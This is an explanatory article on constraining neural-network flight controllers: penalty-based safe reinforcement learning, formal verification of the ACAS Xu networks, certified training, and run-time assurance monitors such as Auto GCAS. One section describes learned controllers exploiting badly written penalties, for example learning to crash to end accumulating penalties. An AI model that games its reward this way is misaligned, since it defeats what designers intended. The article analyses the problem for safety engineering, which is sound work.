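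*Saute RL* reports that a controller can have a lower average safety cost than another but do worse in its worst runs. In a simulated driving task, an unconstrained controller had an average safety cost of 19.9 during training, and its cost exceeded 68 in the worst 1% of runs. A PID-Lagrangian controller reduced the average to 13.7, but its cost exceeded 83 in the worst 1% of runs. The study's own method includes the remaining safety budget in the state, so the controller can respond as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.2 and its 99th percentile was zero, with only slightly less task reward.

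Setting the budget to zero requires that violations essentially never happen, since the cost is never negative. But the multiplier then can't fall, because the measured cost is never below the budget. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that tightening the budget from the customary 25 to zero made Lagrangian methods too unstable to earn a reasonable reward.

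### A limit for every state

State-wise constraints replace the average with a separate requirement for each starting state x, namely that the discounted number of future violations F(x) must be zero. A single multiplier cannot represent these requirements well. If it is large enough to prevent violations near the ground, it makes the controller needlessly conservative at altitude, and an intermediate value may be too small near the ground and still too large at altitude.

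A second network can supply a different multiplier λ(x) for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this network goes wrong. Neural networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a high penalty at a dangerous state spreads to safe states nearby. And as the controller learns to avoid a danger, training includes fewer examples of it, so the multiplier network can stop assigning a high penalty to states that are still just as dangerous.

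To stabilise training, they add the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. They also calculate a target multiplier for each sampled state, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), and train the network to match it, as in supervised learning. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that any controller the process settles on is safe from every starting state in the training distribution. This is a much stronger aim than keeping average cost within a budget. However, the proof describes ideal training, and a real network sees only a sample of the states.

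### Why engineers would still use penalties

A penalty needs only a score, whereas a barrier needs a formula for the limit and a model of how the aircraft responds. The designer can penalise abrupt changes of velocity to make flight smoother, or train a second network on pilots' comparisons of recorded approaches and use its output as the penalty. Comfort and pilot preference have no sharp boundary, so an occasional small violation does little harm. For wear on components, an example from Stooke and colleagues, a limit on the total over many flights is arguably better than a hard limit on each command, because the total is what matters.

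Once trained, the controller needs no model of the aircraft and no optimisation solver. It can also act early if it trains on future penalties, because it can learn by trial and error that banking ten seconds before the fence avoids the penalty, even though the bank does not immediately change the distance to the fence. By contrast, the geofence filter in an earlier section slowed the simulated aircraft to a stop because its first barrier did not account for rolling.

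Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, trained a drone in this way to fly through a simulated forest about 40 metres across. A laser sensor measured distances of up to 4 metres in 36 horizontal directions and at four vertical angles. The network used these distances, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal to choose a velocity, which a conventional controller then carried out. The range of velocities was a hard-coded constraint, because fixed arithmetic scaled every output to it. Keeping clear of trees was a learned constraint. A collision brought a penalty of 1. Coming within a set distance of a tree brought a smaller penalty, which grew as the drone got closer, so the penalties began before the drone hit anything.

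The table gives the share of test flights that reached the goal without a collision. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Training | 100 trees | 200 trees | 300 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| + network layers suited to the laser data | 87% | 70% | 66% |
| + Lagrangian constraint | 97% | 91% | 87% |
| + training in sparse forest first | 97% | 95% | 95% |

The constraint made the largest difference, raising success in the densest forest from 66% to 87%. The reward already included fixed penalties for collisions and for flying close to trees, and all versions shared the same training set-up, so the gain seems to come from the separate cost and its adjustable multiplier, not merely from penalising collisions. The success rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 flights per test. That is too few to measure rare failures, but even the best version failed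 about one flight in 18 in the densest forest. Success there dropped noticeably above 8 metres per second, when the drone had at most half a second between detecting a tree and reaching it.

### Exploiting a badly written penalty

Training improves the score as written, even where the score differs from what the designer meant. Zhang and colleagues anticipated one such problem. Their drone earned points for speed towards the goal, and they capped those points because an excessive reward for flying very fast might have made collisions more likely.

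Other parts of the same design leave loopholes, although the study reports no sign that the drone used them. A collision loses 50 points, but leaving the permitted area loses only 20, so a drone about to hit a tree would lose fewer points by climbing above the permitted area. The constraint also uses the average cost per step. Ignoring discounting, a collision after 100 steps adds 0.01 to that average, and one after 1,000 steps adds only 0.001. Taking a longer route would therefore reduce the measured cost of a collision without making it less likely.

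Penalties that accumulate over time can train a network to crash. If a stalled aircraft loses one point per step and recovery takes 200 steps, it loses 200 points by recovering. If it hits the ground after 50 steps, the simulation ends and it loses only 50. Training therefore favours crashing unless the designer adds a large penalty for it.

### States that training misses

A controller can still fail when its penalty is well written. Suppose a certain combination of ice and wind shear occurs in one simulated flight in 100,000, and the controller stalls every time. These stalls add 0.00001 to the average number of violations per flight, a thousandth of a budget of 0.01. The controller still meets its budget, so training does little to correct the stalls. Designers can simulate the combination more often, but only if they have thought of it.

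A network can also learn a rule that matches the limit only under the training conditions. In a pull-up from level flight, the load factor is roughly 1 + Vq/g, where V is the speed, q the pitch rate in radians per second and g the acceleration of gravity. At 105 metres per second, a pitch rate of 8 degrees per second gives 2.5g. If every training flight is near that speed, a network that stays below 8 degrees per second avoids all penalties for exceeding 2.5g. At 150 metres per second, the same pitch rate gives 3.1g. The training score cannot be used to tell this network from one that has learned how the allowable pitch rate depends on speed.

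Simulator error affects even the states that training covers well. Maximising reward tends to bring the controller up to its limit, as happened with CPO's costs in the robot experiments, and this leaves no margin. If the real aircraft responds 10% more strongly than the simulated one, a manoeuvre planned for 8 degrees per second reaches 8.8. Designers can vary the simulated response between flights so that the network learns to leave a margin. To stay within 8 when the response may be up to 10% stronger, it would have to aim for about 7.3. This does not protect against errors that the designers did not include. The ADRC and drone experiments both ran entirely in simulation, so their violation rates do not include the effect of simulator error.

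## Can a network that learned its limits be proved to obey them?

Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula that engineers can analyse without flying it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated property for every input in a stated region, including inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers have tested many verification methods on the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

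### From a table to 45 networks

The main reason for replacing the original ACAS Xu table with 45 small networks is to save memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, while the networks need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. That network takes the system's other five inputs and scores each possible advisory, such as a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. The system then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

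Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also scores all the states between the entries. Earlier testing of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left almost all of those states untested.

### A two-neuron network, checked by hand

The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is active only when z is positive. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such a network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

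A tiny example shows how verifiers avoid trying every combination. Suppose a network turns an altitude error x, between −2 and 2, into a pitch-rate command y:

```
h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y  = 2h₁ − 2h₂
```

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 5 degrees per second. The quickest method to try is interval arithmetic, which finds the range of each neuron separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2×3 − 2×0 = 6. This bound is too high to prove the limit because it combines h₁ = 3, which requires x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 1.

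Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by keeping x in the bounds. Over the whole range, h₁ is never above the line 0.75(x + 2), and h₂ is never below α(x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

```
y ≤ 1.5(x + 2) − 2α(x − 1)
```

The right-hand side can still reach 6 with α = 0 or α = 1, but with α = 0.75 the x terms cancel and the bound is 4.5 everywhere, which proves the limit.

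If the limit were 4.2, this bound would be too loose, and the verifier would have to branch. When x ≤ 1, the second neuron is inactive and h₁ is at most 2, so y is at most 4. When x ≥ 1, both neurons are active and y = 2(x + 1) − 2(x − 1) = 4. The command therefore never exceeds 4, and the proof needs two cases instead of four. For a limit of 3.5, the same search would return a counterexample, such as x = 1, where y is 4.

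### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to search for an input that breaks the property. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the neuron's activation function. In the example with a limit of 4.2, the property is violated only if h₁ − h₂ is more than 2.1. The algorithm might try h₁ = 2.2 and h₂ = 0. But h₁ = 2.2 means x = 1.2, so h₂ has to be 0.2, and h₁ then has to rise again to keep the difference above 2.1. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Here it would find a contradiction in both.

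Delaying splits saves a lot of work. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

They then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The times in the table are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

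| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Similar situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Holds in 1, fails in 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds in all | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, a separate case: never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds in all | 3 |
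| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Holds | 28 |
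| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Holds | 6 |

The networks failed property 2 because the property itself was faulty. They strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable. Checking property 8 revealed a real disagreement between a network and the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining.

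### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools now compete every year on shared problems. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered the next one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds as in the example above, tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, and branches when the bounds are too loose.

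A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. One of the 2026 problems uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties to be proved concern changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property can span a wide range of distances and speeds. Architecture also affects the difficulty. Another problem uses transformers (the type of network behind language models) cut down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

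Verification has become much faster. Reluplex spent 110 hours on property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks alone, although on older hardware. Those networks are still in the competition, where the time limits for a whole set of problems can total at most six hours. For image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, the tools get 100 seconds per question. For networks as small as ACAS Xu's, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to proving a property of the output.

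Rounding remains a problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a sound proof. In the 2026 competition, the organisers checked each reported counterexample by running the network on it in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues warn that, very close to a limit, the verdict can still depend on numerical details. An engineer could allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 4.99 for a pitch-rate limit of 5.

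### Why correct advisories may not prevent a collision

Properties 3 and 4 forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network could alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. Each advisory would satisfy both properties, but the aircraft's heading would swing back and forth by 3 degrees while it flew almost straight at the intruder.

To rule out collisions, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's motion and so the network's next inputs. One method starts with a small box of possible states. The verifier finds every advisory the network could give in the box, then uses a model of the aircraft's motion to find all the states that could follow. It repeats these steps until the aircraft have passed each other. If no reachable state is a collision, every encounter that starts in the box is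 safe.

However, the set of reachable states tends to grow. If all five advisories were possible at every step, ten steps would give almost ten million sequences. Merging neighbouring boxes keeps the number of boxes down, but a merged box also contains states that the aircraft cannot reach, so the analysis may report a collision that could never happen.

Katz and colleagues left this analysis for future work. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, carried it out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They combined bounds on the network's output with a calculation of reachable states, and proved that networks for systems modelled on ACAS X were safe when the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they loosened those limits, unsafe encounters became possible.

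Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that could lead to them. Even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters in which the original ACAS Xu networks let the aircraft collide. Years of earlier proofs had not ruled out these collisions because they covered only single advisories.

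Engineers can sometimes avoid analyzing the whole flight by finding a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that falls at every step until the aircraft reaches its target. A proof about one step then covers all of them. Lyapunov functions are related to the barrier functions described earlier. One problem in the 2026 competition requires this proof for a neural controller that flies a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. The proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that a verifier can analyze the controller and the motion together. The resulting proof applies to the original equations only if engineers also bound the difference between those equations and the network.

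The region of inputs is hard to define when a controller uses a camera, because nobody can write down the set of all realistic pictures. Another competition problem concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network comes from an earlier study, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which joined the controller to an image generator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and draws the camera's view. A verifier then has four inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

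### Building the properties in

Engineers can enforce a property with a final layer instead of proving that the network has learned it. Min and Azizan wrote five of the ten properties (1, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as convex constraints on the scores. Property 5, for example, requires strong right to have the lowest score, which takes four inequalities, one for each of the other advisories. These inequalities apply when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and about 11 to 23 degrees to the left, with both speeds in set ranges. Properties 6, 9 and 10 take the same form, and property 1 adds a single threshold, for a total of 17 inequalities.

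The other five properties forbid an advisory or leave a choice between two, and the sets of scores they permit are not convex. Suppose the lowest score wins, and clear of conflict must not win. If the scores for clear of conflict, left and right are (5, 4, 8), left wins, and if they are (5, 8, 4), right wins, so both sets of scores are permitted. But halfway between them is (5, 6, 6), where clear of conflict wins. A convex layer therefore cannot enforce properties 3 and 4, which matter most in a head-on encounter. ShardNet, which chooses between several permitted regions, could in principle enforce them. A simpler solution for an advisory system is to leave clear of conflict out of the comparison whenever the intruder is directly ahead.

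In the first version of their study, Min and Azizan tested the 17 inequalities on a public variant of ACAS Xu that also gives horizontal advisories. A plain network broke an average of 0.11 inequalities per test state, and a network trained with penalties had the same results to two decimal places. With the solver-based layer, violations fell to zero. The average error was 7.69, against 7.98 for the plain network, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The layer therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it took about 7,000 times as long to run. When the researchers switched it off after training, the network again broke 0.11 inequalities per state, so the layer enforced the inequalities only while it was running and had not taught the network to satisfy them more often.

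A projection moves a forbidden output to the boundary of the permitted set, where "strong right" has the same score as another advisory. This satisfies the inequalities that encode the constraint, but the software's tie-breaking rule could still select "clear of conflict". Requiring "strong right" to score better than every other advisory by a small margin would prevent this.

Min and Azizan's version of property 6 has a worse problem. It requires the network to advise clear of conflict whenever the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and neither aircraft flies faster than 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's direction. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed from 12,000 feet apart would meet in five seconds. Katz and colleagues had checked their property 6 on only one of the 45 networks, which covers one previous advisory and one time until loss of vertical separation. Without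 such conditions, the layer could suppress a turn that the aircraft needs, and would do so whenever the same situation arose.

### Training towards a proof

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again. Chung and Kousik's barrier-learning method works this way. Retraining changes weights that the whole network shares, so engineers have to repeat even the proofs that had succeeded. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) write in *Training with Hard Constraints* that solver-based loops slow down as the number of state variables grows, and that some solvers return false counterexamples, which cause extra rounds of training.

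Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective instead. In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 6 against a limit of 5, so the penalty would be 1, even though the network's real output never exceeds 4. Training can reduce this penalty by adjusting the weights. The software can also divide the input range into smaller cells. For x from −2 to 1, 1 to 1.5, and 1.5 to 2, the upper bounds are 4, 5 and 5. The penalty is then zero in every cell, which proves that the limit holds over the whole range. An ordinary penalty of zero would cover only the states sampled in training.

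Kong and colleagues used this method to train a controller together with a certificate, a function V that proves the controller is safe under random disturbances. V is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 20 in every unsafe state. On average, it falls during flight until the aircraft reaches its goal. If more than one flight in 20 entered an unsafe state, the average of V would rise above 1, which is impossible because it starts at 1 or less and falls. The aircraft therefore reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 95%.

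The method was tested on a simulated XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, during the change from near-hover to forward flight, using a model with three state variables. Training took about 23 hours and ended with 167,411 cells. Every simulated flight succeeded, but the proof guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most one in 20. Proving a lower chance would require a larger value of V in the unsafe states.

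The method is limited by how quickly the number of cells grows as variables are added. For a standard random process with an adjustable number of variables, Kong and colleagues needed about 7,300 cells for three variables, 61,000 for four and 342,000 for five. The five-variable case took 32 hours, even though they were only certifying the process and not training a controller. The simulated Citation described earlier has ten state variables, twice as many.

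### What sampling can guarantee

Random sampling works with any number of variables, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If a finished controller completes N independent simulated encounters without a collision, engineers can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 3/N. With 1.5 million encounters, that is 2 in a million. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion encounters. These bounds apply only if the simulator produces each type of encounter as often as it occurs in service.

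Kong and colleagues use sampling to train a certificate as well as to check it. They fix most of the network and adjust only its last layer, so that the conditions at all the sampled states form a linear program. The number of samples they need is

```
N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d) / ε
```

Here d is the number of adjustable weights, ε is the largest share of states where the conditions may fail, and δ is the probability that the true share is larger than ε because the sample was unrepresentative. With d = 10, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives about 614,000 samples. The formula does not include the number of state variables. For a process with ten variables, a million samples took about a minute and a half and left at most 0.013% of the states without a guarantee.

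The confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ in this case measures how unlikely a misleading sample was, not how likely a flight is to be safe. The uncovered 0.013% may be concentrated in one region, such as the states just before a stall, and a flight that enters it may stay there for many steps. Kong and colleagues state that the certified probability of reaching the goal holds only if the conditions are also true in the uncovered part, which the samples cannot show.

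## Should the limit sit inside the network or in a separate monitor?

If engineers can't prove before flight that a network obeys its limits, they can use run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the network's commands during flight and replaces unsafe ones. The monitor's test doesn't depend on how the network chose a command, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the unverified controller can also be a human pilot.

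### Switching to a backup

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which combines the unverified controller with a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller that engineers trust. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to 1998 and its use in aerospace to 2001. At each time step, the software:

1. predicts the state that the aircraft would reach if it carried out the network's command
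2. checks whether the backup could keep the aircraft safe from that state
3. passes on the network's command if so, and the backup's command if not.

The aircraft stays safe if it starts in a state from which the backup can recover it. Each accepted command leads to another such state, and after a rejected command the backup carries out the recovery that the previous check confirmed.

For the second step, an explicit monitor tests whether the predicted state lies in a safe set that engineers computed before flight. An implicit monitor instead simulates the backup's manoeuvre from that state, as the escape-manoeuvre method described earlier does. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its manoeuvre could end in a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model error.

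If the earlier aircraft is 100 metres above its floor and descending at 40 m/s, a backup that pulls up at 10 m/s² can stop the descent in 80 metres. If the network keeps commanding a steady descent, the monitor lets it continue for half a second, then switches to the full pull-up for four seconds. A backup that could manage only 5 m/s² would need 160 metres, so the monitor would have had to act much earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the region in which engineers can certify the backup limits the main controller's freedom.

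Switching can also make the controls jerk. If the aircraft is level just above the floor and the network keeps commanding a descent, control may switch several times a second between the network, which pushes the nose down, and the backup, which pulls it up. This "chatter" wears out actuators. A latched monitor avoids it by leaving the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

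Engineers normally verify the backup before flight, but checks during flight can replace this. At each step the backup proposes a complete escape path, and the monitor checks it. If the new path fails, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that this kind of arrangement is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

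### Changing the command as little as possible

A monitor can adjust the network's command instead of discarding it. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. At each step, the filter picks the command that is closest to the network's while still satisfying the barrier condition and the actuator limits.

In the altitude example, a barrier based on stopping distance with α = 0.5 requires an immediate pull-up of 7.5 m/s², rising towards 10 m/s². With α = 2, the required pull-up starts at zero and passes 8 m/s² within about a second. The filter therefore acts earlier and more gradually than the switch.

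Researchers disagree about which design chatters. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter to switching and describe the filter's output as smooth, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. Both could be right, because a filter's output is smooth only if the nearest permitted command changes smoothly with the state, and some enforcement layers, such as CAffNet, can produce commands that jump.

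### The same formula in two places

The filter performs the same nearest-point projection as some enforcement layers, so engineers could run the same arithmetic inside the network's software or outside it. The location matters most when something fails. If the layer is the last step of the network's program, a fault that stops the program also stops the layer. A monitor on its own processor can switch to the backup if commands stop arriving, if the network returns "not a number", or if the optimisation solver finds no answer in time.

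Separate hardware gives no protection if the monitor uses the same false data or the same mistaken rule, as the shared specification on Qantas Flight 72 showed. Monitors therefore need checks of their own. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit failed. Tests of the supporting systems block the manoeuvre when they find a fault.

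The limit's location also affects training. With an enforcement layer inside the network, the optimiser can calculate how the layer changes each output and adjust the weights to account for it. A separate monitor usually acts as part of the simulated aircraft, so it influences the weights only through the rewards that follow.

A monitor adds cost, components that can fail and possible entry points for a cyberattack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor if a simple controller would meet the requirements or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

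Using both a layer in the network and a separate monitor makes sense if the monitor's limit is slightly looser. For example, the layer could keep the commanded bank angle within 60 degrees, while the monitor steps in only if the aircraft's actual bank angle reaches 65. The monitor would then rarely act in normal flight, and an activation would point to a fault or an unusual disturbance. If both limits were 60 degrees, small overshoots could trigger the monitor.

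### ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published its standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to crewed ones. It uses the term "complex function" for the unverified part, which could be a neural network, and surrounds it with four trusted components:

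- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by testing whether independent measurements agree with a known model of the aircraft's behaviour.
- The safety monitor checks the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The recovery function supplies commands intended to keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on the command from whichever source the monitor selects.

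The standard separates the limit from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the altitude example, the limit is the floor and the threshold is 80 metres above it. Crossing the threshold only triggers a recovery, but crossing the limit counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system.

Engineers also have to establish coverage, the range of conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. Suppose a network is meant to fly between 20 and 60 m/s, the monitor is reliable up to 55 m/s, and the recovery function works only above 25 m/s. The system then covers 25 to 55 m/s. Engineers must either restrict the network to that range or develop another monitor and recovery function for the remaining speeds.

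A recovery function can be very simple. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of low-altitude cargo drones in which crossing a geofence ends the flight, so that the aircraft doesn't reach a populated area. In another example, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic recovery function as a backup, and a pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

The trusted components must meet a high standard because safety depends on them rather than on the network. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the second edition, explain that these components need the same design assurance level as the function the network performs. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the components need level A.

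Several monitors may call for different recoveries at once. The standard requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would take longer to develop and cost much more.

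### What a network learns from a monitor

A monitor can also protect an aircraft during training, when a reinforcement learning agent tries many bad commands, but the network may learn to rely on the monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, investigated this by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, starting from different random seeds.

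The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Half trained with PPO, which learns only from the current controller's behaviour, and half with SAC, which also reuses older experience. In the docking tasks, the researchers compared four monitors, each pairing an explicit or implicit check with switching or filtering. The monitors enforced speed limits, one of which fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres towards 0.2 m/s at the target.

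The researchers also varied how they used the monitor during training, then tested each trained agent 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it. The table shows average results for PPO in two-dimensional docking with an explicit switching monitor.

| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps that broke a limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
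| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Monitor's corrections recorded as the network's own commands | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its reward and success drop significantly without the monitor. They found that this sometimes happened, depending partly on the random seed. With an implicit switching monitor in the same task, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of tests with the monitor but 34% without it. When agents were penalized for each intervention, the gap was smaller (73% with the monitor and 46% without). In three dimensions, agents trained with this penalty did about as well without the monitor (92%) as with it (89%).

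The table shows another kind of dependence that this definition misses. Agents trained with the monitor but no penalty docked almost as often when it was removed, but they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. The monitor had enforced the limits during training, so training gave these agents little incentive to learn them. An engineer who counted on both the network and the monitor to enforce the limits would have only the monitor. Agents trained with a penalty for each intervention broke a limit on fewer than one step in 500.

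Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a monitor and penalising violations worked best overall. If training must be safe, as on a real aircraft, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the agent each time it intervenes. They prefer explicit switching monitors, which let the agent explore freely until the last moment.

The evidence for training without a monitor is mixed. With PPO, agents often did better when they trained with the monitor and a penalty, as in the table. That set-up did worse in some of the SAC experiments, but SAC agents rarely docked. In the SAC tests that match the table, no set-up succeeded more than 6% of the time, and the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

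*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reached different conclusions about both the monitor and the algorithm. Its agents stabilised a pendulum, a pole on a cart and simulated quadrotors, and chose how long to wait before the next command. Longer waits earned more reward as long as the system stayed stable. A backup controller took over when the predicted next state was unsafe, and each override deducted 100 points from the agent's reward.

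Removing the monitor shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, depending on the task. On the pendulum, the average wait was only about 0.09 seconds with PPO, compared with 0.40 seconds with DQN, which reuses past experience as SAC does. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalties were rare, and that algorithms that reuse experience can learn from each one repeatedly.

The tasks and penalties differ too much for this study to overturn the earlier one, so it is still unclear when training with a monitor improves the finished network. Both studies support penalising interventions, though. After training with that penalty, the SAC agents in the 2026 study had an intervention rate of 0%, while agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty for the same condition had violation rates of up to 35%.

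### Limits in flight

NASA's F-15 programme put hard-coded limits around a network that kept learning in flight. Its weights kept changing, so a proof completed after training would not have covered it. The aircraft had no mechanical backup. NASA ran the learning algorithm on a separate processor and kept the control laws in a system with four redundant channels, whose software met stricter requirements.

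A "floating limiter" restricted the signals through which the network adjusted the control laws. Such a limiter typically keeps a signal inside a window that can move only slowly, so the signal can't jump. Engineers could also limit the network's weights.

The flights tested how the network adapted to failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes a simulated jam of a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces that control pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports an abrupt change in the aircraft's pitch stability.

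On the F-15, the limits were hard-coded, and the network learned to correct the aircraft's response. Because the limiter applied to the network's signals and not to the aircraft's state, it could not rule out the roll oscillations that occurred in some tests.

Auto GCAS has no learned part. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre (a roll to wings level, then a 5g pull-up) and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. It is an implicit, latched Simplex monitor with a human pilot as the unverified controller.

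Hobbs and colleagues describe one of its saves. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By 2019, the system had saved eight pilots.

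The Guardrails tests on the X-62 VISTA also applied hard-coded limits to a human pilot's commands. Learned agents have flown the same aircraft, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots on board who could take over. No flight test has shown that Guardrails works with such an agent, although its formula would treat the agent's commands the same way as a pilot's.

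Nagarajan and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement on an experimental aircraft that engineers have flown for two decades. Its neural network learns how the aircraft's real behaviour differs from the designers' model, and the final limit is the judgement of a human safety pilot, who takes over if something goes wrong.

### False alarms and trust

A monitor that intervenes when nothing is wrong can lose its users' trust. During development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" (an automatic pull-up when no collision is imminent) would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They would then lose its protection in a real emergency.

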